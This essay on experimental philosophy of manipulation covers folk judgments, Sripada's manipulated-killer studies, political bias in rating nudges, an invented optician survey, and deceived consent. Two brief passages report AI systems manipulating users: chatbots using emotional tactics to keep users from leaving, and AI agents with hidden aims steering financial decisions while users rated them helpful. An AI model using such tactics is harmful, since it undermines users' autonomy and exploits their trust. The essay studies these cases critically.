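Researchers need to know what people's criteria for manipulation are before they can find out whether an AI assistant has changed them. People often can't state their criteria, and philosophers who consult their own reactions have the same difficulty.

Experimental philosophers use surveys and experiments to study the judgments that philosophical arguments rely on. They could study manipulation to describe the folk concept, to find out which features of a case lead people to call it manipulation, or to expose judgments that depend on something irrelevant. Fischer and Sytsma (2022) divide the field similarly in *Projects and Methods of Experimental Philosophy*.

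### Describing the folk concept

Philosophers often make claims about what ordinary people think. Robert Kane, for example, wrote in 1999 that most people start out believing that nobody can have free will if earlier events determine everything we do. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, describe how Eddy Nahmias and colleagues tested this in one of the field's first studies. Participants tended to say that a person who steals a necklace in a universe where everything is determined this way still acts freely. Later experimenters found that people tend to give the opposite answer when the description is abstract.

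Theorists of manipulation make a similar claim when they say people commonly count guilt trips as manipulation. Osman and Bechlivanidis didn't test this, because they asked only about influence outside awareness. In a simple survey, researchers could describe what Janice's father did and ask whether he manipulated her. If 85% of respondents said yes, a theorist who disagreed might still be right, but she could no longer claim that common sense supports her view. Fischer and Sytsma point out that such findings help decide who has the burden of proof.

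Frank Jackson, who thinks philosophers should analyze folk concepts, suggested in 1998 that they could usually just consult their own intuitions or ask their students. Sytsma and colleagues explain that a show of hands in class is not enough, because students can see how others vote and may want to agree with their professor, and the professor may see the result he expects. Individual questionnaires and a careful count avoid some of these problems.

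### Why a manipulated killer seems unfree

It is harder to find out why people judge a case as they do. The best-known attempt that involves manipulation comes from the debate about free will. Incompatibilists believe people can't be free if earlier events determine their actions, and compatibilists disagree. The incompatibilist Derk Pereboom imagines neuroscientists who manipulate a man called Plum into killing a woman. Plum reasons well and acts on desires he endorses, which are the conditions compatibilists usually set for freedom. Yet he seems unfree.

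Most philosophers on both sides share this reaction but explain it differently. Incompatibilists think Plum seems unfree because he isn't the ultimate source of his desires. Many compatibilists think he seems unfree because people assume the manipulation has damaged his ability to judge and choose. Sripada (2011) argues in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* that reflection alone is unlikely to settle this. Readers fill in the details of a story differently, and psychologists have found that people are bad at identifying what produced their reactions.

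Sripada gave 240 people a story about Bill, who thinks carefully, decides to kill a woman he hates and afterwards fully endorses what he did. In one version, a scientist called Dr. Z has raised Bill from infancy and secretly scripted his life so that he would want her dead. In the other, a different family adopts Bill before Dr. Z can begin, and Bill comes to hate the woman by chance. Among participants who read that Bill's hatred arose by chance, 91% agreed that he killed her of his own free will, compared with 36% of those who read that Dr. Z had raised him.

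Participants also rated two kinds of psychological damage. One was corrupted information, such as Bill having been misled about the woman or never having learned why killing is wrong. The other was a conflict between the killing and who Bill really is "deep down inside". The more damage participants saw, the less free they thought Bill was, with correlations ranging from -0.44 to -0.65.

Sripada then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one thing's effect on another passes through a third. For example, hot weather leads to more drownings because it leads more people to swim. If drownings were equally common on hot and cool days with the same number of swimmers, swimming would account for all of the heat's effect. Using structural equation modeling, a more elaborate version of this method, Sripada estimated that the two kinds of damage accounted for 82% of the effect of Dr.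 Z's involvement on judgments of freedom. The remaining effect was not statistically significant. He concludes that people respond to damage, as compatibilists say, and not to the origin of Bill's desires.

This analysis doesn't show which judgment came first. Someone might agree that the "real Bill" did not want to kill because they already thought Bill was unfree. One of the statements about damage, that Dr. Z constrains Bill to act differently from how he wants to act deep down, is also close to a statement about freedom.

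Sripada's second study provides better evidence because he changed what participants read about Bill instead of only asking what they assumed. Another 120 people read the version with Dr. Z, plus a paragraph saying that Bill had learned right from wrong, knew the truth about the woman and had values that permitted killing her. Average agreement that Bill suffered from corrupted information was 30%, compared with 63% in the first study, and 66% of participants said that he acted freely. But the paragraph also said that Bill was not a robot or acting on an irresistible impulse, which comes close to telling people that he is free.

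These results don't show what criteria people use for everyday manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls what happens to Bill "global manipulation", in which someone programs most or all of a person's mental states, often by extraordinary methods. Janice's father, by contrast, left her values as they were and used her love for her parents. Sripada also asked whether Bill was free, not whether Dr. Z manipulated him. And because Dr. Z's plan was always secret, the results can't show whether secrecy mattered to participants.

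De Freitas and colleagues applied the statistical method to an everyday case in their experiment on chatbots that try to stop users from leaving. They found that the tactics made people want to quit the app partly because people perceived the tactics as manipulative. For three of the five tactics, perceived manipulation mattered at least twice as much as politeness or the emotional tone of the message. This explains how people respond to perceived manipulation, but to find their criteria, researchers would have to explain why people perceive a tactic as manipulative.

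### When judgments follow politics

Some of the features that affect people's judgments shouldn't matter. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, studied attitudes to nudges, ways of steering people's choices without forbidding anything or changing financial incentives. One nudge is to tell people how others behave in the same situation. Some participants read that a government could use this nudge to get more high earners to claim tax breaks, and others read that a government could use it to get more poor people to claim help buying food.

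Tannenbaum and colleagues then asked participants to put the example aside and judge the technique itself. Participants rated how much they supported and opposed it, and how ethical, unethical, coercive and manipulative it was. The researchers combined these answers into one score.

Liberals and conservatives each approved of the same techniques more when the example served their own side's political goals. In another experiment, all participants read about the same law, which encourages companies to enroll employees in retirement plans automatically, but some were told that the Bush administration had enforced it and others that the Obama administration had (in reality, both had). The table shows the estimated bias towards one's own side in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary.

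| Participants | What the researchers varied | Bias of "very liberal" people | Bias of "very conservative" people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 462 US adults | Goal of the policy | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 355 US adults | Administration | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 107 senior state and local officials | Goal of the policy | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 48 US mayors | Goal of the policy | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The result for the mayors was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.079), which is unsurprising with only 48 mayors. When the researchers described the techniques to members of the public without mentioning a goal or an administration, liberals and conservatives rated them similarly.

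Because Tannenbaum and colleagues combined six ratings, it is unclear how much politics affected what people called manipulative rather than what they approved of. Which administration adopts a policy can also be relevant to whether that particular policy is manipulative. If manipulation is indifference to people's reasons, someone who distrusts an administration might reasonably suspect it of manipulating employees. But participants were supposed to judge automatic enrollment in general, and one administration's motives have little to do with that. A theorist who learned that people find a technique manipulative would therefore need to know which example they had in mind.

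### A study that would test the theories

The theories introduced earlier disagree about whether manipulation requires secrecy, an intention to cause a mistake, or indifference to the target's reasons. Researchers could vary these features separately. The study below and its numbers are imaginary.

Nina, an optician, has hung a picture in her shop that shows how a street looks to someone with advanced eye disease. Tom sees it, becomes frightened and books an eye test. These facts stay the same in every version of the story, but three others vary:

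- **Secrecy.** Either Tom doesn't know that Nina hung the picture to influence him and couldn't easily find out, or she tells him why she hung it and how she expects him to react.
- **Intended mistake.** Nina wants customers to be either more frightened than the risk warrants or only as worried as it warrants.
- **Indifference.** Nina would either keep the picture whether or not it showed customers a reason to have a test, or take it down if it didn't.

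The story uses fear because Tom may remain too frightened even when he knows that Nina wants him to be. If she wanted him to believe something false instead, he would probably stop believing it once she admitted this.

The three features give eight versions. If people think manipulation is hidden influence, they should call only the four secret versions manipulation. If they think it is trickery, in Noggle's 1996 sense, they should pick the four in which Nina intends to cause a mistake. If they share Klenk's criterion, they should pick the four in which she is indifferent. The more of these features a version has, the more inclined people with a cluster concept should be to call it manipulation.

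Some people may think any influence through emotion bypasses reason and is therefore manipulative. They would presumably judge all eight versions alike, because Tom books out of fear in each. Klenk thinks bypassing reason is harder to make measurable than secrecy. The study doesn't test whether manipulation can be a form of pressure, because Nina doesn't pressure Tom. Researchers could add versions in which she keeps asking him to book.

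Suppose that 800 people take part and 100 of them read each version.

| Secret? | Mistake intended? | Indifferent? | Participants who say Nina manipulated Tom (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 10% |
| Yes | No | No | 20% |
| No | Yes | No | 40% |
| No | No | Yes | 35% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 50% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 45% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 65% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 75% |

With these numbers, an intended mistake adds 30 percentage points to the share of people who see manipulation, indifference adds 25 and secrecy adds 10. Most people don't treat secrecy as necessary, since 65% see manipulation in an open version, and most don't treat it as sufficient, since only 20% see manipulation when secrecy is the only feature present.

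These numbers are consistent with people having a cluster concept in which secrecy has a low weight, but also with no individual having such a concept. Suppose that 30% of people go only by whether Nina intends a mistake, 25% only by indifference and 10% only by secrecy, while 10% call every version manipulation and 25% call none of them that. The open version with an intended mistake and indifference would then be called manipulation by the 30%, the 25% and the 10% who call every version manipulation, which adds up to the same 65%. The other rows match too.

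To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to ask each person about several versions. Someone who judges only by secrecy would change her answer only when the secrecy changed. The order of the versions might affect the answers, so researchers should vary it and also analyze each person's first answer separately.

Experimental philosophers should ask onlookers whether someone is being manipulated, because the person targeted may not know enough to judge. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes an experiment in which people discussed financial decisions with AI agents, some of which had manipulative aims. Most participants called the two kinds of manipulative agent helpful (87% and 79%), compared with 98% for a neutral agent. Some participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, but most did not.

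The researchers should also ask separately whether Nina manipulated Tom and whether she did anything wrong, since people can approve of manipulation. As Sripada's work suggests, they should check what participants assumed, because someone may read that Nina wants customers to be only as worried as they should be and still suspect her of wanting to sell glasses. To check for political bias, they could replace the eye test with a donation to a liberal or a conservative cause. If the answers differed greatly between the two versions, that would mean they partly reflect what people think of the cause.

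Sytsma and colleagues note that experimenters always need assumptions to connect a general philosophical claim with a specific prediction. Here, we must assume that people understand the stories and apply their own concept of manipulation correctly, and that the theories are supposed to describe that concept. A theorist who only wants to say how regulators should use the word "manipulation" could accept all these results and keep her theory.

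### Do judgments differ too much to be trusted?

If people's judgments are unreliable, even a well-designed survey may reveal little about manipulation. Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich raised this worry about judgments of knowledge in 2001. Weigel (2009), in *Experimental Philosophy Is Here to Stay*, describes one of their cases. Bob thinks that his friend Jill drives an American car, because she has driven a Buick for years. He is unaware that someone stole the Buick and Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Asked whether Bob knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it, 75% of Western participants said he only believes it, while 57% of East Asian participants said he knows.

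Weinberg, Nichols and Stich concluded that philosophers shouldn't treat their own intuitions about such cases as evidence without explaining why theirs are better than other people's. According to Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, Edouard Machery's *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* also draws dramatic consequences from demographic differences in intuitions. Jongepier and Klenk similarly worry that existing theories of manipulation may reflect the intuitions of philosophers from rich Western countries.

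Joshua Knobe, an experimental philosopher, thinks later research points the other way. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (2019), he cites 30 studies in which a surprising pattern found in one group also appeared in others. Stich and Machery (2023), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, call his account "seriously mistaken". In a passage that Downes quotes on his website, they count 90 studies, with more than 75,000 participants, that report demographic differences. Knobe replies that many of these concern personality or styles of thinking, not culture, age or gender. In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, he adds that even studies that find differences between groups show surprising robustness.

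Both sides can be right about the numbers. Suppose researchers repeated the study of Nina in two countries, and her indifference added 25 points in one and 15 in the other. The difference might be statistically significant, but people in both countries would still treat indifference as a reason to call her manipulative. For a theory of manipulation, that agreement would matter more than the ten-point difference. The difference would be more serious if indifference added 25 points in one country and nothing in the other.

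Stable judgments can still be wrong. *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (Knobe 2021) reanalyzes a large cross-cultural survey about whether free will is possible in a universe where earlier events determine everything. 47% of participants thought it was possible and 53% thought it wasn't. About half of them were wrong, whichever answer is right, and this would be true even if every country were split the same way.

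A person's judgments can also be stable yet contradict each other. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, points out that studies in which a dirty desk or a hot drink seemed to change people's moral judgments have failed to replicate. But people do respond differently when researchers describe the same choice in terms of lives saved or lives lost. Knobe suggests that their intuitions about each description may be stable but inconsistent with each other. The same may be true of someone who defines manipulation as hidden influence but calls her mother's open sulking manipulative, in which case asking her again won't resolve the conflict.

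Tannenbaum's results are compatible with Knobe's view. The experimenters changed people's judgments by giving them a different example, not by moving them to a different room, and people on both political sides responded in a predictable way. Such a bias is easier to correct than random variation, because researchers can remove the political example or give everyone one from each side.

### Competence, reflection and expertise

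Some philosophers think quick survey answers are the wrong kind of evidence. According to Antti Kauppinen, only the judgments of competent speakers who have reflected on a case count. Someone who reads Nina's story in 20 seconds and confuses "manipulated" with "persuaded" tells us little about either concept.

Weigel describes an attempt to test whether reflection makes judgments more reliable. Earlier experimenters had asked people about a man who, without knowing it, has a device in his head that gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. Participants were less inclined to say that he knows the temperature if they had just read a clear case of knowledge, and more inclined if they had just read a clear case of ignorance. Weinberg, Joshua Alexander and Chad Gonnerman then compared people who enjoy thinking hard with people who don't. The order of the cases affected the two groups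 in opposite directions, as if those who enjoy thinking hard were overcorrecting.

This counts against the idea that a thoughtful temperament is enough, but not against Kauppinen's requirement. As Weigel acknowledges, enjoying thinking isn't the same as having compared many cases and arguments over the years. Researchers could test reflection more directly by telling participants about the other versions of Nina's story, asking them to explain their answers and letting them change their minds. If the order of the versions then stopped mattering, reflection would have helped.

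People can also reflect without a degree in philosophy, so the claim that experts judge better than other people is a separate one. Jongepier and Klenk mention the possibility that manipulation is a technical concept that takes expertise to grasp. If it is, expertise would matter here as it does in deciding what counts as a recession. But "manipulation" is an ordinary word, and a theorist who wants to explain what Janice could accuse her father of can't begin by assuming that Janice doesn't understand the word.

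There is some evidence that philosophers' judgments are unusual. Fischer and Sytsma cite a list of 20 studies in which lay people's judgments arguably differed from the textbook consensus. They also report the suggestion that philosophers' theories influence their judgments. If so, someone who has long defended the hidden-influence theory may no longer find guilt trips manipulative, and their judgment would be a poor reason to think that guilt trips aren't manipulative. But a difference between philosophers and lay people doesn't show which group is right.

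The officials and mayors in Tannenbaum's studies showed at least as much political bias as the public, despite their experience. They are experts in policy rather than in manipulation, so philosophers might do better, but someone would have to show this. We can check a doctor's diagnosis against a blood test, but it is hard to think of a similar test for a philosopher's verdict on Nina that doesn't already rely on a theory of manipulation.

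Sripada argues that his participants were sophisticated enough to understand his story. Many imagined it as incompatibilists say one should, with no damage to Bill's mind, and they tended to call Bill free. The participants' answers also followed the pattern leading compatibilists had predicted. So lay people can respond to subtle features of a case even if they can't name them.

Philosophers are probably better than most people at constructing cases and noticing contradictions. They are more likely to see that a story leaves out the influencer's motive, or that an objection to one tactic applies equally to another. These skills help them design the survey and explain its results, but don't give them a reason to replace everyone else's answers with their own.

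### What people mean and what manipulation is

Fischer and Sytsma distinguish two uses of judgments about cases: analyzing a concept and establishing a truth about the world. A good survey can come close to settling what people mean by "manipulation", including which influences they call manipulation, which features matter to them, and how far they agree. A theorist who says that ordinary people think manipulation requires secrecy is making a claim about those people, and the imagined results for Nina would refute it.

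We need a further premise to get from what people mean by "manipulation" to what manipulation is. If a theory is only meant to describe the folk concept, the survey bears on it directly. If an influence is manipulative because well-placed people would judge it so, the survey matters to the extent that its participants were well placed. And if manipulation, like a recession, can exist whether or not people recognize it, their answers are evidence only if they are fairly good at recognizing it. We can't learn which of these premises is true from a survey about Nina. Jongepier and Klenk have this gap in mind when they doubt how much lay surveys can reveal about the nature and value of manipulation.

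Some philosophical arguments rely on intuitions about cases, so it matters what produces those intuitions. Incompatibilists who use Plum's case start from the intuition that he is unfree. Sripada points out that they can't easily replace this intuition with a general argument against free will, because such an argument would apply equally to people whom nobody has manipulated, making the manipulation in the story irrelevant. Someone who rejects the hidden-influence theory because Janice's father seems manipulative also relies on an intuition. If people stopped finding him manipulative once they read that he really was sick with worry, the case would be weaker evidence against the theory than it seemed.

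Surveys are even less able to settle why manipulation matters. Suppose Tom learns that 65% of participants say Nina manipulated him. He may still wonder whether she wronged him, since the picture got him to have a test he needed. To answer that, he has to decide whether she owed him a fair impression of the risk even if a frightening one did him more good.

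## How much should a theory change when people's judgments contradict it?

Suppose researchers ran the study of Nina the optician, and most people said she manipulated Tom even though she had told him why she hung the frightening picture. A philosopher who thinks manipulation must be hidden could give up the theory, change part of it, or keep it and say that these people are wrong. Klenk leaves open how a revision should work, but he suggests looking to experimental philosophy and bioethics for help.

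### Two standards for a definition

Klenk distinguishes two standards for choosing a conception of manipulation. A conception has narrow appropriateness if it captures all cases of manipulation and nothing else, even if no one can use it to write a rule or design an app. Broad appropriateness also depends on moral and practical considerations, such as what happens when people adopt the conception.

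He argues that hidden influence, as a criterion for manipulation, fails the narrow standard. In one of his examples, a real-estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies to attract buyers. The agent is manipulating the buyers even if they know exactly what he is doing. The criterion also covers too much, because it often seems legitimate to influence the many decisions people make through mental processes they aren't aware of. By the broad standard, the criterion has the advantage of seeming easy to apply, but it leaves victims to protect themselves by becoming more alert.

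A survey might find that 80% of people call the agent manipulative even when the buyers realize the smell is meant to influence them. By the narrow standard, this would be evidence against the hidden-influence theory if people are fairly good at recognizing manipulation.

By the broad standard, the result also matters because it describes the people who will have to use the definition. If a trade association gave a "no manipulation" badge to every agent who hides nothing, most buyers would misunderstand the badge, even if the 80% were wrong about manipulation or had picked up their opinion from a rival association's advertising. So a theorist who has good reason to discount people's judgments as evidence may still have to consider them when she chooses her words.

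Practical considerations can also favor a definition that most people reject. Inspectors might find it easier to prove that an agent hid something than that he pressured buyers, which would give a regulator a reason to ban only hidden influence. Klenk considers it unresolved how far such considerations should outweigh accuracy.

### Adjusting principles and judgments to each other

The best-known method for resolving conflicts between theories and judgments is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Someone who uses it starts with her judgments about cases and with principles that might explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she changes whichever she has less reason to keep, and she continues until her judgments and principles fit together. She may have to give up any of them.

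Rawls admits only "considered" judgments, which excludes those that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. This filter would exclude the judgment of a subscription company's owner who calls his six cancellation screens fair, and that of a customer who has just lost her temper with the screens. But it would keep the judgment of a user who calmly and confidently finds invented buyers acceptable because her shopping assistant has taught her to. To exclude that judgment, a theorist has to ask where it came from.

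Norman Daniels (1979) distinguished narrow from wide reflective equilibrium (unrelated to Klenk's two standards). In narrow equilibrium, a person's principles fit her judgments about cases. In wide equilibrium, both also fit her background theories, such as theories of how people make decisions. Daniels wanted these theories to have some support of their own, so that they don't just repeat the judgments they are supposed to test.

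A defender of the hidden-influence theory might look for such support in psychology. If people could easily resist any tactic they noticed, hidden tactics would be especially dangerous, and a theorist would have a reason to classify them separately. But this finding about which tactics work wouldn't show that Janice's father did not manipulate her when he openly made her feel guilty, and in her case the tactic did work.

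Reflective equilibrium is common in bioethics. In *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference*, Earp, Lewis and colleagues (2021) explain that the field had no unifying theory in the 1970s, and that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress led the development of a framework that people with different theories could share. Its four principles are respecting autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and being just. Since the principles can conflict, bioethicists often adjust them to fit judgments about cases.

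For example, a hospital might want to give each kidney to the patient who will live longest with it, but also to treat everyone on the waiting list equally. The staff may think it unfair to pass over a woman who has waited six years for a newcomer who would live only slightly longer. They could then apply the first principle only when the difference in survival is large. But if they learned that the woman would live only a few weeks with the kidney, they might instead give up their judgment that passing her over is unfair.

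Earp and colleagues ask whose judgments should go into this process. Bioethicists have traditionally used their own, though doctors and patients may judge differently. Researchers who consult other people usually collect their views and then do the adjusting themselves. Others discuss the problem with participants until they agree on an answer. A theorist of manipulation could do the same by showing people where their judgments conflict with her theory, or with each other, and asking what they would change.

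The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that an equilibrium "may be no more than a reshuffling of moral prejudices". A person with consistent prejudices would have no conflicts to resolve. Earp and colleagues answer that judgments need some credibility before anyone fits them together, and that experiments can help establish it by checking whether irrelevant factors produced the judgments. But each experiment rules out only the factors it tests, so a judgment can pass several experiments and still be a prejudice.

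### From survey results to what people ought to do

Earp and colleagues describe four ways researchers argue from people's judgments to ethical conclusions: parsimony, debunking, triangulation and pluralism. Researchers can use these approaches separately or together.

Parsimony is a reason to give some weight to any judgment that the relevant people consistently make. John Beverley and James Beebe asked people about a parent who could donate tissue to save a child. People's judgments about the parent's responsibility to donate depended mainly on whether anyone else could help, rather than on the biological relationship. Parsimony therefore gives a philosopher who thinks the responsibility comes from biology the burden of explaining why her view conflicts with these judgments, but it doesn't show that she is wrong.

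Debunking a judgment means reducing its weight by showing that something irrelevant influenced it. In one experiment, people watched a video of a child having a finger pricked. Those told the child was called Samuel thought the child was in more pain than those told the same child was called Samantha. Such impressions would be a bad reason to treat boys' pain differently from girls'.

Attempts to debunk people's judgments can also fail. When people decide whether a doctor killed a patient or let him die, they go largely by whether the patient wanted to die, while the usual distinction depends on whether the doctor did something or only refrained from doing something. David Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues found that doctors and medical students judged such cases much as everyone else did. We therefore can't dismiss the judgments by saying that people don't understand the medicine, though everyone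 could still be making the same mistake.

If experts and lay people disagree and neither side's judgments have been debunked, researchers can try triangulation, which means adjusting one or both views until they fit together. If equally good reasons support both views, researchers can accept both, a position called pluralism. Ivars Neiders and Vilius Dranseika asked people at what stage of dying they would want to be declared dead, and the answers varied widely. One response is to let people choose the criterion for their own death, within reason.

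Pluralism is harder to apply to manipulation. A user could choose which tactics a health assistant may use on her, but her choice wouldn't determine which tactics are manipulative. And a regulator judging a commercial that a million people will see can't use a different definition for each viewer.

Triangulation comes closest to addressing a conflict between a philosopher's theory and a survey, but it doesn't specify how much to change on each side. Earp and colleagues suggest asking what the concept is for, a question they take from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. That question leads back to conceptual engineering.

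### Changing a concept on purpose

The case for conceptual engineering is that an inherited concept may serve its purpose poorly. Philosophers argued for years about the difference between active and passive euthanasia. Earp and colleagues report that newer concepts, such as physician-assisted suicide and withdrawing life-sustaining treatment, have made it easier for experts and the public to discuss the ethics and the law, and this did not require anyone to discover what "passive euthanasia" really meant.

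Klenk adds that the choice of conception affects what engineers build. Engineers who think of trust as a matter of reliability will design a different system from those who think of it as a matter of benevolence. He sees a similar reason to prefer a conception of manipulation that doesn't mention intentions, because AI systems generally seem to lack them. Even if a survey showed that most people think manipulation has to be intentional, designers would still need a word for what a system does when it wears people down without intending anything.

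The objection that a new concept changes the subject goes back at least to 1963. P. F. Strawson raised it that year against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to replace vague everyday concepts with precise scientific ones. Strawson compared this to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Similarly, if Janice asks whether her father manipulated her, a regulator doesn't answer her question by saying no because the legal definition covers only hidden influence.

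The objection shows only that the regulator shouldn't use his definition to correct Janice, and the definition may still be a good one. But sometimes a new concept does correct people. One of Carnap's examples was "fish", which once covered whales. People who learned that whales breathe air and nurse their young didn't complain that zoologists had changed the subject, presumably because they had always wanted the word to group similar animals. A new definition of manipulation could correct ordinary judgments in the same way if it did better at something people already use the word for, such as warning each other about certain kinds of influence.

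### Consent obtained by deception

When jurors at Bill Cosby's second trial for sexual assault asked for the legal definition of consent, the judge told them to decide for themselves what it meant. Sommers (2020), in *Commonsense Consent*, asked whether people think someone has consented if they agreed because of a lie. On the leading philosophical view, consent must be free, competent and informed, so an important lie makes it invalid. Courts often take the same view.

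In each of her stories, someone agrees to something only because of a lie about a fact that matters to them. Participants rated how much the person had consented, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (very much).

| What the person agrees to | The lie | Average consent rating |
|---|---|---|
| A police search | The police are looking only for drugs (they want to find guns) | 82 |
| Sex | The man is not married | 77 |
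| Buying a house | The house has no termites | 73 |
| Ankle surgery | Insurance will cover it | 67 |
| Sex | The man does not have HIV (he does, and infects the woman) | 49 |

Participants disapproved of the married man's lies, rating his behavior 85 out of 100 for wrongness on average, but only 12% rated the woman's consent below 50. A theorist who thinks deception invalidates consent can respond to these results in at least three ways.

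A theorist could revise her theory when people's judgments contradict it. Paul Robinson and Joshua Kleinfeld argue that criminal law should follow the community's sense of justice, partly because people may not obey laws that seem unfair to them. Sommers rejects this approach because communities can be wrong. She also notes that between an eighth and a half of participants, depending on the study, did not accept that deceived people had given real consent.

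Sommers bases her more specific objection on an experiment about which lies undermine consent. In one story, a man called Brett volunteers for a medical examination. He cares much more about whether the students will learn from it than about which part of his body they examine. But participants thought a lie about the body part undermined his consent more than a lie about the educational value. Sommers argues that consent is supposed to let people decide by their own standards what is worth doing, and that a concept of consent can't serve this purpose if it leaves out what Brett cares about.

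This is a strong reason not to revise the theory, but it assumes the theorists are right about what consent is for. Many of Sommers's participants stressed that a deceived person could still have said no. They may use "consent" mainly to say that someone had a real chance to refuse, which is also worth knowing.

The theorist could instead explain the judgments away: perhaps participants took "consent" to mean simply saying yes. Sommers tested this with two stories in which Kevin gets Ann to sleep with him, either by lying about being married or by threatening to reveal an embarrassing secret. Ann says yes in both, and other participants had rated the two tactics as about equally wrong. But the average consent rating was 76 for the lie and 31 for the threat, so participants weren't just recording that she agreed. They might have rated her consent higher after the lie because they blamed her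 for being gullible, but they could equally have blamed her for telling Kevin her secret.

Another experiment showed that participants gave the consent moral weight. A patient having surgery on one leg is considering having a bunion removed from her other foot, but only if her insurance covers it. In one version, the surgeon admits that it doesn't, she refuses, and he removes the bunion anyway. In the other, he lies about the insurance and she agrees. When he had lied, participants agreed less strongly that he should be punished for operating against her wishes (5.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.2). But their average consent rating in that version was only 42, so people don't accept deceived consent equally in every case.

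Sommers thinks participants distinguish lies about the essence of an act, such as which body part someone will examine, from lies about anything else. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) points out that testing this explanation requires a measure of essence that doesn't itself rely on ideas about consent. Otherwise "essential" might just mean "what people think consent depends on". Even if the explanation is correct, it only describes the criterion people use, and discrediting their judgments would still require an argument that the criterion is a bad one.

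The remaining option is to recognize two concepts. In *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2021) found that people's judgments of whether consent is valid depend on whether the person is able to make autonomous decisions, but not on whether they use that ability. Whether the decision itself was autonomous seems to affect how wrong people think the act was. So there may be one concept for whether the patient was able to decide about her foot, and another for whether she made an informed decision. Judges could then tell jurors which one the law uses.

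This would prevent misunderstandings, but it wouldn't end the disagreement. Theorists and lay people both use "consent" to decide whether the surgeon had the right to operate, and he either had it or he didn't. If someone said he had consent in one sense but not the other, we would still need to know which sense gives him that right.

A theorist can also respond to a conflict by revising something else. The legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld was convinced that lying to get sex isn't rape, so he proposed basing rape law on a right to "self-possession" instead of consent. *No Way Around Consent* (2013) replies that his principle still gives consent a crucial role, and that any acceptable principle must allow that rape by deception is possible. Sommers suggests that such cases may not seem like rape because people think deceived sex is consensual. If so, Rubenfeld's conviction gave him no reason to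 stop basing rape law on consent.

### Pressure that its target notices

If 85% of people said that Janice's father manipulated her with his open guilt trip, a defender of the hidden-influence theory would have the same options as the consent theorist.

She might first try to explain the judgment away. Perhaps people assume that the father hid something, such as his intention to make Janice feel guilty. Researchers could add a sentence saying that Janice knows exactly what he is doing and why. If the figure then fell from 85% to 30%, the judgment would be much weaker evidence against the theory than it first seemed.

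People might also be calling him manipulative only because they disapprove of him. To test this, researchers could use Sommers's method and find an open threat that people consider equally wrong, such as a father saying he will stop paying for his daughter's college if she goes. If people called the guilt trip manipulation much more often than the threat, disapproval alone couldn't explain their judgments.

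If the judgment survived both tests, the theorist would have to ask whether she has more reason to keep the judgment or her principle. The principle explains why Iago manipulates Othello, and it separates manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, which usually happen in the open. But she could keep most of these advantages by saying that hiddenness makes *some* influences manipulative and giving up only the claim that nothing else does.

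To reject the judgment, a defender of the hidden-influence theory would have to tell Janice that she is wrong about what her father did, without being able to point to a fact that Janice has missed or an irrelevant factor that misled her. The theorist of consent is in a better position because she can at least point out that participants ignored what mattered most to Brett. So defenders of the hidden-influence theory should revise it to fit the judgment, unless they find a new argument for requiring secrecy.

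Recognizing two concepts also works better for manipulation than for consent. "Covert influence" and "manipulative pressure" describe different dangers, and the same company can be guilty of both. A regulator could require disclosure to address covert influence and one-click cancellation to address pressure. These rules are compatible, whereas the two concepts of consent led to opposite answers about the surgeon.

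Klenk warns that if manipulation comes in different types, calling an app "non-manipulative" is misleading unless its designers specify which type they mean, and a single ethical response to all manipulation becomes harder to justify. Jongepier and Klenk see an advantage in distinguishing types, because it may help explain why only some manipulation is morally problematic. They suggest, for example, that sulking to get one's way might always be bad while comforting a friend is fine, though both are arguably manipulative. The distinctions seem worth making despite the problems Klenk raises, since a label that names the tactic is also more useful to customers.

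But a theorist who accepts two concepts of manipulation has revised her theory. She began by saying that manipulation is hidden influence, and her theory now covers hidden influence but leaves open what else counts as manipulation. She may have practical reasons to propose a law that covers only the hidden kind, but she should call it a law against covert influence. Otherwise, a customer who struggled through six cancellation screens might be told that the company didn't manipulate her.

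### Defer or overrule?

Some theorists think a theory of manipulation should defer to the ordinary use of the word. Their best argument is that ordinary use determines what the theory is about. A philosopher who rejects one common verdict may be correcting a mistake, but if she rejects most of them, it is doubtful that she is still discussing manipulation. Philosophers also have no independent test for manipulation that would entitle them to overrule nearly everyone.

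Deference has another advantage in law. Sommers points out that defendants have a right to know in ordinary language what the law forbids. If a statute used "manipulation" in a sense that only specialists understand, a salesman could break it without fair warning.

The best argument against always deferring to people's judgments is that the judgments conflict. Someone who defines manipulation as hidden influence but calls her mother's open sulking manipulative is wrong about either the definition or the sulking. A theorist who points this out is using one of the person's own judgments to correct another, and her job includes doing this, not just recording that people believe both.

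This argument justifies overruling people only when the theorist can give them a reason that doesn't presuppose her theory. She can't tell whether she has one just from how many people hold each view. To put Sommers's objection to people who think Brett consented, researchers could ask whether they would want their own agreement to count if someone had lied about the only thing they cared about. If they changed their minds, the theorist would no longer need to overrule them. If they understood the objection and still disagreed, she would have to reconsider whether consent has the purpose she assumed.
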